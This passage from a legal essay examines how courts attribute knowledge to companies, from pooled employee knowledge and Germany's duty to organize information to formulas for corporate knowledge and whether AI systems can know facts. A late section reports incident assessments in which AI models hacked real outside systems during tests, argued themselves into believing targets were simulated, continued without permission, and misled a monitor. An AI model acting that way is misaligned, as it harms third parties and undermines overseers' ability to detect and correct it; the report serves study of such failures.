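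The judges found enough evidence against individual executives. The companies' scientists had studied smoking and disease for decades, and their results circulated in reports and memos. In 1977, a Philip Morris lawyer warned the company's president that a jointly sponsored project had found that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. Executives still kept telling the public that the science was unsettled. When a chief executive publicly contradicts the company's research and internal memos, the judges wrote, a court may infer that he intended to deceive, even if no one can prove that he saw the memos.

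The inference worked because the same conclusions about smoking appeared in so many documents that an executive could hardly have missed them all. When each employee has only a fragment, as at the nursing home, no one in charge has received the conclusion.

### A sum that nobody understood

Even if a court is allowed to add up the facts that different employees know, it is possible that nobody in the company drew the conclusion that makes those facts matter. Diamantis points out that any set of facts implies infinitely many further conclusions, and that no company could know them all.

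In SAIC's case, employees who knew about the other clients may have considered the question and honestly decided that there was no conflict. Tatel noted that the jury could have believed them, accepted that their view was reasonable, and still pooled employees' knowledge to find that SAIC knew about the conflict. Oddly, the company would then have "known" something that the people who had put the facts together did not believe.

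American courts face a similar problem when several police officers each know part of what would justify a search. The law generally allows an officer to act on instructions from a colleague who has sufficient grounds. Courts disagree about whether a court may add together facts that the officers never shared with each other.

In *United States v. Massenburg* (2011), Davis described how two officers in Richmond, Virginia, answered an anonymous report of gunfire one night in March 2009. About four blocks from the reported shots they stopped four young men, one of whom was Tyerail Massenburg. Officer Gaines asked to pat him down for weapons. Massenburg refused, and Gaines frisked him anyway and felt a gun. The other officer, Fries, had noticed a small bulge in Massenburg's jacket pocket but had not mentioned it to Gaines. (The gun turned out to be in his waistband.)

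The Fourth Circuit would not count the bulge toward Gaines's grounds for the frisk and held the search unlawful. Gaines didn't know about the bulge, so he could not have relied on it. The judges said that adding up what officers had not shared would weaken the rule that discourages unlawful searches by keeping their results out of court, because an officer without good grounds might search anyway in the hope that a colleague had seen something useful. They also asked whether a court that pools incriminating facts must pool facts in the suspect's favour too. The same court had recently declined to treat officers as knowing favourable facts that only their colleagues knew.

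Other courts are more willing to pool officers' knowledge. The Eighth Circuit attributes other officers' knowledge to the arresting officer if there was "some degree of communication" between them. A lawyer's post, *The Fourth Circuit rejects giving ESP powers to searching cops* (2011), points to other appeals courts that did not require the officers to have shared the relevant facts. The courts were still divided more than a decade later, when Zimmerman's *Applying the Collective Knowledge Doctrine to Searches and Seizures of Abandoned Property* (2023) compared recent decisions from the Fourth and Tenth Circuits.

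The comparison with companies has limits. An officer needs grounds before she searches, so a fact she learns afterwards can't guide her decision. A court that adds up the officers' knowledge also excuses them for not talking to each other. Adding up employees' knowledge has the opposite effect, because the company that failed to connect its information is held liable. Someone could therefore agree with the Fourth Circuit about Gaines and still think Sawyer should lose.

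That reply justifies making the company responsible, but it does not show that the company understood anything. A court could go further and attribute to the company only the conclusions that a competent person would draw at once from the combined facts, as a doctor would from the hospital patient's prescription and blood results. This avoids the absurd result that a company knows everything its files imply. However, the test depends on what someone would have realized had the facts reached him, which is close to what the company ought to have known, so Tatel would again call this constructive knowledge.

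### Whether the precedents ever established the doctrine

In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argue that the cases usually cited for the doctrine did not establish it. Diamantis quotes their warning that the doctrine "could in fact punish a company for its negligence".

Their reading fits most of the older cases. Steere, Riss and the Bank of New England could all have lost even if no one had combined what different employees knew, and the Tenth Circuit reversed Inland's convictions.

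Sawyer and T.I.M.E.-D.C. are stronger counterexamples, because in both cases the judge did combine what different employees knew. So Hagemann and Grinstein go too far if they mean that no company ever lost a case on that basis. Their claim is stronger for serious crimes, since both companies faced only small regulatory fines.

Judges who dislike the doctrine have also read the Bank of New England's case too narrowly. Cowin wrote that the bank's guilt rested on a supervisor's individual liability, but the jury acquitted both head tellers. Silberman and Tatel wrote that the finding of intent depended on specific employees, but the jurors may have relied instead on the bank's indifference as an organization.

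A more recent conviction also counts against the idea that the doctrine is a myth. In 2016 a federal jury found the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric guilty of knowingly and willfully breaking pipeline safety rules, in a prosecution brought after a gas explosion killed eight people. A lawyer quoted by Diamantis said it was the first such case in decades to succeed on a theory of collective intent.

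### Corporate knowledge in the courts since 2020

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, sided with the critics in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020). Shareholders alleged that a maker of surgical gowns had misled investors about how well the gowns protected doctors and nurses, and that some employees had known about the problems. The judges held that employees' knowledge alone did not show that the company had meant to deceive. The shareholders had to connect those employees to the statements. The judges accepted that, in rare cases, a statement could be so dramatically false that someone responsible for it must have known.

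*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned pharmacies that allegedly overcharged government health programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that scienter, the knowledge required by the False Claims Act, depends on what a defendant actually thought and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. The justices did not decide how to determine a company's beliefs from those of its employees, so Tatel's ruling stands. But facts that nobody has connected are difficult to describe as a belief. The justices also said that reckless disregard covers people who are aware of a substantial risk that their claims are false, though they left open whether it might cover others. If awareness is required, a plaintiff who blames a company's structure may still have to find someone who saw the risk that the structure created.

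## The middle position: a duty to bring information together

Anyone holding the three sums of money in Diamantis's example could add them up in a few seconds, so not knowing the total is a poor excuse. Someone holding ten thousand receipts in four currencies would have a much better excuse. Some scholars and courts have looked for a rule that reflects this difference by treating an organization as knowing what it could and should have put together.

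### Effort and obviousness

Diamantis starts with what employees learn at work and asks how far a further conclusion is from that knowledge. The distance depends on the person reasoning as well as the problem. Most adults solve x = 2 + 3 at once, while a six-year-old may need to count on his fingers. Most adults need paper and time to solve 4x = x⁵ + 3x³, which many mathematicians would find easy.

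For a company, he measures the distance by two factors, effort and obviousness. Effort means the resources this particular company would need to design, install and run a system that gathers the information from its staff and puts an employee in a position to know the conclusion. This can be any employee, even one with no power to act on the conclusion. Obviousness is the share of comparable companies whose systems would have put one of their own employees in that position. Companies are comparable if they are similar in size, industry and complexity, and perhaps in their history of misconduct. The less effort a conclusion takes and the more obvious it is, the stronger the case that the company knew it.

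He developed this test because philosophers' accounts of group knowledge did not suit large companies. Jennifer Lackey holds that a group knows something only if a significant percentage of its members do, which is stricter than *respondeat superior*, where one employee's knowledge is enough. Frederick Schmitt holds that a group can know something that no member knows, provided that every member would accept the reason for it as the group's reason. A company of 100,000 people may have no reason that all of them would accept in this way. Diamantis adds that under Schmitt's account a company could avoid knowing anything technical by hiring one untrained summer intern.

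The two factors also let the standard change with technology. Sawyer Transport's managers said that checking 9,000 drivers' logs a month would cost too much, and with paper records they may have been right. A computer could now compare electronic logs with police citations in seconds. A false log that was only information in the company's files then could therefore count as the company's knowledge today.

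A weakness of the effort factor is that it depends on the systems a company already has. Diamantis accepts that a company with crude systems and inexperienced compliance staff must spend more to reach the same conclusion. Taken alone, the factor would favor companies that had neglected their systems for years. The obviousness factor corrects for this if better-run competitors exist, but if the whole industry has neglected a check, the conclusion it would have produced is not obvious for any company. Diamantis answers that regulators and legislators can push an industry to improve, after which more conclusions become obvious.

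The test would also be expensive to use. Under the older rules, a court mostly needs evidence of what employees knew. Under this test, it would also need experts to estimate the cost of a system and describe what other companies do, and a company could not be sure beforehand where a court would draw the line. Diamantis thinks the test is worth these drawbacks because he believes the older rules push companies to check too little or too much. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it needs to be examined separately.

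### Three conclusions the hospital missed

Diamantis's test, like the First Circuit's rule, starts from what employees know, so it would leave out blood results that only software had read. Even if a member of the hypothetical hospital's staff had read them, the hospital would still have missed at least three conclusions, and the test does not treat them all alike.

The plainest conclusion is that the dose was too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The prescription and the blood results were both in the hospital's logs. A program could check for this with little effort, using a list of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys and a rule that warns a pharmacist when a patient on one of them has poor blood results. If 90 of 100 comparable hospitals had such a check, the hospital knew of the danger under this test. If 55 had one, the hospital might have been negligent, but a bare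 majority is not enough to make the conclusion obvious.

The ward notes are a harder case because they mentioned only that the patient was drowsy and had hardly passed urine, which might have made an attentive doctor suspect a kidney problem. To catch this, someone would have to read every note with that possibility in mind, or the hospital would need software that could interpret passing remarks. If few hospitals manage either, this hospital counts as having had the information without knowing what it implied.

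The third conclusion lay in the model's activations, where a probe could have detected a dangerous dose. The hospital had neither the activations nor the probe, and no comparable hospital could have read the activations. Under both factors, the hospital did not know what the pattern showed.

Much depends on which hospitals count as comparable. If the class covers all hospitals, it includes those where a pharmacist compares each new prescription with the patient's test results by hand. If it covers only hospitals that let AI agents prepare discharge papers, it may include only a handful, and perhaps none has yet connected its agents. The hospital could then defend itself by pointing to other early adopters that were just as careless. The wider class seems fairer, because a drug that builds up when the kidneys are failing is just as dangerous whether a person or an AI agent writes the discharge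 note.

### The German duty to organize information

German civil law reaches a similar position through a duty to bring information together. The starting point is section 166 of the Civil Code, which concerns people who make declarations, such as contractual offers, on someone else's behalf. If a declaration's legal effect depends on what a person knew or ought to have known, the relevant person is the representative who made it. But a principal who gave specific instructions cannot rely on the representative's ignorance of facts that the principal knew. The section does not cover cases where an organization's negotiator is unaware of a fact that a colleague knows.

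The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, addressed that problem in a ruling of 2 February 1996 (case V ZR 239/94) about a sale of land. It held that an organization must arrange its internal communication properly, which has three parts:

- **Storing.** Staff must record a fact if it is likely enough to matter legally later. The court judges that likelihood from the time when they learned the fact, without hindsight.
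- **Passing on.** Staff who can see that a fact matters to colleagues must make sure it reaches them.
- **Retrieving.** Staff who are about to act must ask for information that they have reason to expect elsewhere in the organization. How hard they must look depends on the importance of the occasion and the difficulty of the search.

If an organization neglects these tasks, the law treats it as knowing what it would have known had it carried them out properly. The main justification is that someone who buys land from a large organization should be treated the same as someone who buys it from a single owner. A single owner would have known all the facts himself, so the buyer should be no worse off for dealing with an organization. But a single owner also forgets things, so the buyer should be no better off either, and the court warned against treating organizations as knowing more than any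 human being could keep in mind. Another justification is that whoever gains from dividing up work should also bear the risks of doing so.

The hospital did the first of these tasks by storing both the prescription and the blood results, but it failed to pass on or retrieve the results. Anyone could see that results showing kidney failure mattered to whoever was prescribing, and a new prescription is an obvious occasion to look for them. German scholars have begun to debate whether the duty covers facts that only a machine has handled.

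German judges do not apply this reasoning to every kind of liability. Section 826 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for intentionally harming someone in a way that offends good morals. In a ruling of 28 June 2016 (case VI ZR 536/15), the Federal Court of Justice held that a company is liable under this section only if one of its senior representatives personally meets all the conditions, including the required state of mind. A claimant cannot establish that state of mind by combining what different employees knew. A German court could therefore treat the hospital as knowing about the dose when deciding the consequences of a contract, but still refuse to find that the hospital intentionally harmed the patient.

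### Two bank managers who never spoke

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016) depended partly on whether two bank employees had any duty to talk to each other. In November 2009 Marija and Dragutin Kojic, who had experience as property developers, agreed to put $436,161.97 into a plot of land in the Adelaide suburb of Old Reynella in return for a half share. The buyer was a company run by Smelisha Blanusa, whom they had known since about 1980. The Commonwealth Bank was lending the company $480,000 toward the price.

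Steven Barnden looked after Blanusa's accounts at the bank. He knew that the bank's mortgage would cover the whole plot and secure the company's other debts as well as the new loan. He also knew that the Kojics wanted a half share, and he had told a conveyancer that there was no time to put them on the title before completion. A Mr Coombe looked after the Kojics' accounts. He knew what they expected to get for their money, but not what the mortgage secured. Each man knew whose accounts the other managed, but they did not discuss the deal. In 2011 the bank took possession of the land and sold it for $975,000.

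The trial judge combined the two managers' knowledge and concluded that the bank had known the Kojics misunderstood the mortgage and were in effect making an unsecured loan. He found that the bank had acted unconscionably, which Australian law forbids, and ordered it to pay $636,796.47. Coombe had testified that he would not have drawn the cheque if he had known the money would buy no interest in the land.

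The Federal Court of Australia reversed this decision. All three judges thought the Kojics should lose even if the bank knew everything the two managers knew between them. Neither manager knew that the couple misunderstood the mortgage, and the bank could assume that the couple, as experienced developers with a conveyancer, had asked about it. The judges also held that the trial judge should not have combined the managers' knowledge.

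Justice Edelman doubted that the bank could have done anything differently. When the judges asked what it should have done, the Kojics' barrister said that it should have given the whole transaction to one officer. But Coombe had managed the Kojics' accounts since 2002, and learned only in the week before completion that Barnden was acting for the other side. A bank may also have to keep one customer's affairs secret from another, so a rule that penalizes it for not sharing information could conflict with its duty of confidence.

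The judges left open whether knowledge could be combined in some cases. Chief Justice Allsop wrote that this may be possible, depending on the law in question, if one officer has "a duty and opportunity to communicate" a fact to another. The Kojics' barrister had conceded that the managers had no such duty. Justice Besanko therefore left the question for a later case, in which a court would have to decide what kind of duty is enough and where it comes from.

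An older Australian judgment, which Edelman discussed, shows how such a duty might arise. One officer learns a fact and goes on holiday, and his replacement learns a second fact. It may then be the replacement's job to find out the first. Chief Justice Bray thought it a fallacy to say that the company did not know both facts. Edelman replied that this may be constructive knowledge, since it relies on what the replacement ought to have found out.

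Edelman suggested another way to hold the worst companies responsible. If a company sets up procedures to ensure that no individual knows enough, or if those who design its procedures are reckless about serious consequences, the company may act unconscionably even though no individual does. A court would then blame the company for failing to get the information to the right people, and would not need to pretend that a single mind had put the facts together.

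The German court created a general duty to communicate, whereas Allsop would look for a duty the officer already has. His approach fits the hospital better than the bank, because people who treat the same patient normally have to tell each other about dangerous test results, and confidentiality seldom prevents this. The two software agents owe no duty to anyone, so if the hospital has replaced the staff who used to pass on the results, the duty has to fall on the people who set up and supervise the agents.

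### A formula for what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to quantify the middle position. Extended cognition is the philosophical theory that a notebook or phone can be part of its owner's mind. Perrier applies it to companies, arguing that what a company knows depends on how quickly and reliably its people and machines can produce an answer.

Each route to an answer is a pipeline. At the hospital, a pipeline might search the records, have a language model write an answer, and have another program check it. T is the average time this takes, e is the chance that it goes wrong, and τ is a reference time that sets what counts as slow:

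score = f(T) × (1 − e), where f(T) = 1 / (1 + T/τ)

An instant answer gives f = 1, and an answer that takes exactly the reference time gives f = ½. If the errors in the three steps are independent of one another, the chance that everything goes right is:

1 − e = (1 − search error) × (1 − writing error) × (1 − checking error)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline. Under the formula, the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

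Suppose the hospital's software could answer "Is this dose safe for this patient's kidneys?" in 2 seconds. The reference time is 10 seconds, and the error rates are 5 percent for searching, 10 percent for writing and 2 percent for checking.

f(2) = 1 / (1 + 2/10) = 0.833

1 − e = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838

score = 0.833 × 0.838 ≈ 0.70

The score before rounding is 0.698, so the hospital knew that the dose was unsafe if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8. The score also falls just short of 0.7, the threshold Perrier uses in a simulation.

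Perrier also matches the scores to legal categories. A company has actual knowledge only if it has run a reliable pipeline and obtained the answer. If a good enough pipeline was available and nobody ran it, the company has constructive knowledge. Willful blindness requires a deliberate choice, as when a regulator warns a firm about suspicious payments and a manager tells staff not to run a search that would take seconds. Nobody at the hospital ran the search or decided against it, so even with a high score the hospital would have only constructive knowledge.

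### Testing the formula

The simulation compares two imaginary companies that search 62 invented documents, some of which use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company uses a slow keyword search, while the other searches by meaning and has a language model check the results. The keyword search scored zero on two of the four questions because it missed the relevant documents.

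It answered the other two questions without errors but scored only 0.62 and 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7, because it took about 6 seconds instead of 2. A court is unlikely to hold that a company didn't know something just because finding it took four seconds longer.

The reference time causes this result, and Perrier gives no rule for choosing it. In another of the paper's examples, an energy company runs a daily check for signs of price-fixing. The check takes 10 minutes and is 99 percent accurate, and Perrier says the company then has actual knowledge of whether it is complying. The check scores 0.98 with a reference time of one day, but 0.02 with the 10 seconds that the simulation's scores imply.

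Someone must also choose the threshold, which is supposed to reflect the stakes or the legal standard. These can conflict. A serious criminal charge is a reason to set the threshold high, to protect the accused, but a danger to patients' lives is a reason to set it low, so that hospitals look harder. The formula doesn't determine which matters more.

Perrier acknowledges that errors may not be independent either, and recommends that companies measure the combined error where they can. With the hospital's figures, the score could fall on either side of a 0.7 threshold. It could be anywhere from 0.69, if the three steps never fail together, to 0.75, if their failures overlap as much as possible.

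The formula also counts the checking step only as another chance of error, even though a check is useful because it catches earlier mistakes. Removing the check, with everything else unchanged, raises the hospital's score from 0.698 to 0.71, so installing a checker that is right 98 percent of the time would take the hospital from knowing to not knowing. The remedy is to measure how often the final answer is wrong after the check and use that figure instead of multiplying the steps.

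Perrier suggests replacing each measured error rate with a cautious upper limit that depends on how many tests the company has run. One standard method adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate, where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds this limit. If the hospital has tested each step 200 times and accepts a 5 percent chance, the method adds about 8.7 percentage points to each error rate, which lowers the hospital's score to 0.52.

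Such caution makes sense when a company wants to prove that it knew it was obeying the law, but less sense when a prosecutor wants to prove that the company knew of a danger, because the company could then limit what it is held to know by testing less. Perrier partly addresses this problem by treating the use of a high-stakes system without any validation as evidence of recklessness.

A more basic difficulty is that the time taken to answer a question is measured only from when someone asks it. The hospital could have had its answer in 2 seconds, but nobody thought to ask. The AI agents in Li and colleagues' experiments also failed to ask.

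The hospital could instead run a standard list of questions about every patient. With 500 patients and 30 questions each, the system would produce 15,000 answers in a little over eight hours of computing. At the error rate in the example, about 2,400 of those answers would be wrong. Some would miss a danger, and others would be false alarms that a nurse or pharmacist would have to read and dismiss. Faster software would not reduce the time staff spend reading the answers. In this respect Diamantis's idea of effort is better than a search time, because it includes everything it takes to put an employee in a position to know. The list would also cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought of.

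### Whether this is negligence under another name

Judge Tatel's objection to pooling, that it treats carelessness as knowledge, also applies to the middle position. Diamantis replies that his test demands more than negligence does. On his account, a company is negligent if it misses what a simple majority of its peers would have found with modest effort, but it knows something only if a large majority of them would have been in a position to know it and the conclusion took relatively little effort. He cites the legal scholar Warren Seavey's example of a man who attends medical school but is too lazy or too dull to become a doctor. If people counted as knowing everything that reasonable effort would have taught them, this man would carry an average doctor's liability for the rest of his life.

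This reply shows that the test is stricter than ordinary negligence, but not that it measures something other than negligence. Missing what nearly everyone else notices with almost no effort is very careless, but people often do it. A driver who leaves his headlights on all night has missed something obvious and easy to check, but he didn't know they were on.

Diamantis has a better argument, based on how juries judge experts. Suppose a doctor denies realizing that a patient's redness and swelling meant an advanced infection. Jurors cannot look into her mind, so they listen to other doctors explain how easily she could have known and whether they would have known it themselves. Juries therefore already decide what an individual knew partly by considering how obvious the fact was and how much effort it would have taken to recognize it.

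For the doctor, though, they are evidence, and she can still persuade the jury that she was exhausted and really did miss the infection. Under Diamantis's test, the hospital could count as knowing of the danger even if it proved beyond doubt that nobody there saw it. He accepts that all corporate knowledge is "in a sense, constructive knowledge", since a company has no mind of its own. That is true, but *respondeat superior* still requires a person who was aware of the facts.

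The middle position is therefore more convincing for some laws than for others. It works well when a court must decide who bears a loss, as in the German land case, or when a statute already covers what a company ought to have known. It fits badly with crimes that a company must commit "knowingly", and with the U.S. Supreme Court's view in SuperValu's case that fraud under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. Legislators who want to punish companies for failing to connect safety information could make that failure a separate offence with proportionate penalties. Prosecutors could then charge the hospital with what it did wrong, which was failing to compare its prescriptions with its blood results.

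## Attributing the knowledge to the model itself

In the hospital example, perhaps only the assistant's software read the blood results, and the pattern linked to a dangerous dose was in a model's activations. One could say that the model knew. This might mean that the model should answer for the harm, like a nurse who saw the danger and kept quiet. Or it might mean only that the model held the information in a way that lets a court impute it to the hospital or the developer, as courts impute a clerk's knowledge to his employer. Someone could accept the second, weaker claim and still think it absurd to hold a model responsible.

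### Whether a model could answer for the harm

A court can ordinarily hold only a legal person answerable, meaning something with its own legal rights and duties. Legal persons need not be human or conscious. Companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River are both legal persons. The law can grant some rights and duties without the rest. An American company, for example, has nearly every constitutional right but cannot refuse to incriminate itself at a criminal trial. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, contrast "clustered" theories of personhood with "singularist" ones.

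Limited legal personhood for AI would probably begin with responsibility for debts. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Chopra and White argue for personhood in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They point out elsewhere that companies and children may also need others to act for them, so a model's inability to hire a lawyer would not rule out personhood.

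The best practical argument for personhood is that an AI system may cause harm for which no human is clearly responsible. Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, expects cases in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* in which nobody can trace an AI system's action to a human design choice. Forrest compares this with an employee who exceeds his authority. The company may escape liability, but the employee may be personally liable. If an AI system exceeded its authority, there would be no employee to sue.

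Forrest's case for personhood is mainly about protecting a sentient AI from mistreatment, perhaps by having a court appoint a guardian to sue on its behalf. She imagines an AI that spreads false and damaging messages about people, "knows what it is doing" and intends to do it. Even then, she thinks courts should look for the humans responsible rather than make the AI answer for the harm, at least when such cases first arise. She reasons that people who build AI can foresee that it will sometimes act on its own, so they should answer for the results.

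The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is more firmly opposed to personhood. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, Bryson (2018) recommends a paper she wrote on the subject with Tom Grant and Diamantis. The three warn that new kinds of legal person have sometimes been accountable but unfunded, or well funded but not accountable.

A model owns nothing, so a patient who won a case against the hospital's assistant would collect nothing unless someone had set money aside for it. The companies that built and used the model would have an excuse to tell the patient's lawyers to sue it instead of them. It is also hard to see how a court could punish a model, since someone else would have to pay any fine, and the developer can retrain or delete a model without a conviction.

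Compulsory insurance could pay the patient, but it doesn't require the model to be a person. Forrest discusses a scheme in which everyone who deploys AI publicly must register and insure it. She worries that the fund might run short and that the insurance might encourage recklessness.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes how Idaho became the first American state to rule out personhood for AI, in 2022, after a representative warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Utah passed its own law in 2024. Elsewhere the question remains open, but insurance and ordinary claims against companies could help people harmed by AI more than personhood would in nearly every way.

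### When software can be said to know a fact

The more modest claim needs a definition of knowledge that could apply to software. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, asked when an artificial agent knows something and when the law can attribute that knowledge to the person it acts for. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out the four conditions from their later book. An artificial agent knows a fact if and only if:

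1. the fact is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information;
3. the agent can use the information to do its job; and
4. the agent acquired access to the information through a reliable process.

In Chopra's example, Amazon's website knows a customer's address in this sense. The address is correct, the software can find it without an impossibly long search, and Amazon uses it to deliver books. The fourth condition excludes flukes, such as a correct address that a programming error put in the customer's file.

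These conditions give different results for different parts of the hospital's assistant.

| Condition | The agent with the blood results: "Her kidneys are failing" | The model writing the note: "This dose is dangerous for her" |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes |
| Ready access | Yes, the results are in its context | Perhaps, but the rest of the model's calculation may not draw on the pattern |
| Can use it | Yes, if it can report the results when asked | Unclear, because the note contained no warning |
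| Reliable process | Yes, if the laboratory's data arrive correctly | Only if the pattern seldom appears when a dose is safe |

So the agent with the blood results knew that the patient's kidneys were failing. By the same test, the agent that read the prescription knew which drug the doctor had ordered. Neither agent knew that the dose was dangerous, because neither had both facts. It is less clear whether the model knew this while writing the note.

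The third condition matters most. The developer could give the model the same ward notes again and ask whether the dose was safe. If the model explained the danger, that would suggest it could use the information, even though it had not done so in the note. Some doubt would remain, because the question itself might have led the model to work out the danger for the first time. If the model answered wrongly however the developer phrased the question, someone with a probe could use the pattern but the model could not.

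A system that meets all four conditions may still not have actual knowledge in law. Chopra and White start from an example by the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a passer-by asks a man whether he knows the time, and the man says yes while reaching for his phone. In everyday speech he knows the time, because he has ready access to it. But by the standard of Sulyma's case, which requires awareness, he doesn't know it until he looks.

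### Models that explained away the evidence

Even a model's developer can find it difficult to tell what the model knew, as one real case shows. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

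Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September 2026 Anthropic revised that account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. The company said it had been wrong to describe the models' beliefs so confidently based only on Claude's own statements.

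For the assessment, researchers read the models' actions and written reasoning, questioned the models at various points in copies of the transcripts, reran parts of the transcripts with changed evidence, and used tools that translate activations into words. They trusted the written reasoning and the answers most, though models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions, and the wording of a question can change the answer.

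The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent of them.

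This comparison is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. Each copy saw one result in isolation and answered a direct question about it, whereas the model in the incident had a long history of earlier actions and nobody had asked it about the result. The copies' answers are evidence of constructive knowledge, much like a jury's view of what a reasonable person would have noticed, but they do not establish that the model itself had noticed the same thing at the time.

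The paused transcripts come closer to showing what the model could recognize during the incident. Soon after it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it carried out the plan, that figure was near zero, even though it had since received more evidence that the systems were real. It also admitted possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27 percent, compared with 13 percent).

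If a person's answers changed like this, one might suspect that he had talked himself out of believing an uncomfortable fact. Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning, but found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading.

The activations provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those actions the translation tool produced a statement that the surroundings were real. However, such tools can invent statements, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

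Changing the evidence affected what the model wrote more than what it did. At one point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11 percent of reruns, and in about 88 percent when the signs of a real system were stronger. It went beyond the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns either way. When researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

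### Knowing that the target was real

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real website. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model treated it as part of the test. When researchers asked whether the target was a real operating company, the model answered yes 89 percent of the time. It also answered 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the company's system, but when asked who had given permission, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

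Whether Opus 4.7 thought it had permission to access the company's system is a more important question than whether it knew the company was real. The reruns suggest that permission also had more effect on its behavior. It went on to engage with the system in about 69 percent of unchanged reruns, and in about 67 percent when researchers added evidence that the company was real. The figure fell to 23 percent when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they put an explicit prohibition in the instructions.

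A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, did try to check whether its surroundings were real. It spent a long time testing the internet connection and wrongly concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, however, it backed away in only 5.5 percent of attempts. A single run is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do with the same information.

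Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an incident that did not begin with a misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately switched on internet access for its tests. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the four incidents it disclosed. More evidence may not settle what the models knew, because Anthropic's researchers disagreed even about what it means for a model to believe something.

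### What would be gained by saying that the model knew

Knowing whether a model missed a danger or disregarded it can help developers decide what to fix. Clearer instructions may be enough if the model missed the danger because its instructions were unclear, but if it recognized the danger and carried on, the developer probably needs to change its training. Opus 4.7 responded to notices about permission, while Mythos 5 often carried on after writing that its target might be real. Developers can use this difference without deciding whether either model is a legal person.

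A court would gain much less. The outside organizations could not recover damages from Mythos 5, and a finding that the model knew of the risk could distract from people's decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practiced on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. The other skipped these exercises and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it is reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A version that received a wider set of them later averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

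A company could also use a model's stated beliefs as a defense. If Mythos 5 wrote that everything was simulated, its developer might argue that nobody, not even the model, knew of any real danger. Results from Anthropic's monitoring software show why a court should be wary of this defense. One monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers ran the monitor without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

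### Whether there has to be a knower below

Imputing knowledge seems to require someone who has it. In DeMott's forgery example, the court can treat the collector as knowing about the fake because her dealer knew. If the hospital's assistant can't know things any more than a filing cabinet can, there may be no knowledge to impute to the hospital. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, report a similar argument that software's actions can bind its users only if the law recognizes the software as an agent.

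Recognizing the model as a knower creates the opposite problem, though it is less serious than it looks. The developer could blame the model, saying that it understood the danger and acted beyond its instructions. But a clerk's knowledge does not excuse his employer, and Forrest notes that a company would typically be responsible for an AI that the law treated as its agent. To escape liability, the developer would need a further rule, such as one that made the model solely liable or excused companies whenever their AI exceeded its instructions, and lawmakers can refuse to adopt one.

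The better reply to the first problem is that a court can attribute information to a company without finding that any person or system within it knew that information. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has never treated intent as simply a description of someone's mental state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it. They would treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies, and would address the systems' legal status separately.

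Hacker's 2018 study of German private law, *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, applies similar reasoning to knowledge. He imagines a company whose AI recommends which plots of land to develop and which to sell. The AI has no information on which plots are polluted, but pollution correlates with other features in its data, and it recommends selling the polluted plots. The company sells one without a warranty, and the buyer later claims that the company fraudulently concealed the pollution.

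Hacker distinguishes two kinds of AI knowledge. Explicit knowledge includes the recommendation and any reasons that staff can read directly from a simple model. Implicit knowledge is information encoded in the model that another program could recover with more effort. If that program could not recover the information, he would treat the AI as legally ignorant of it.

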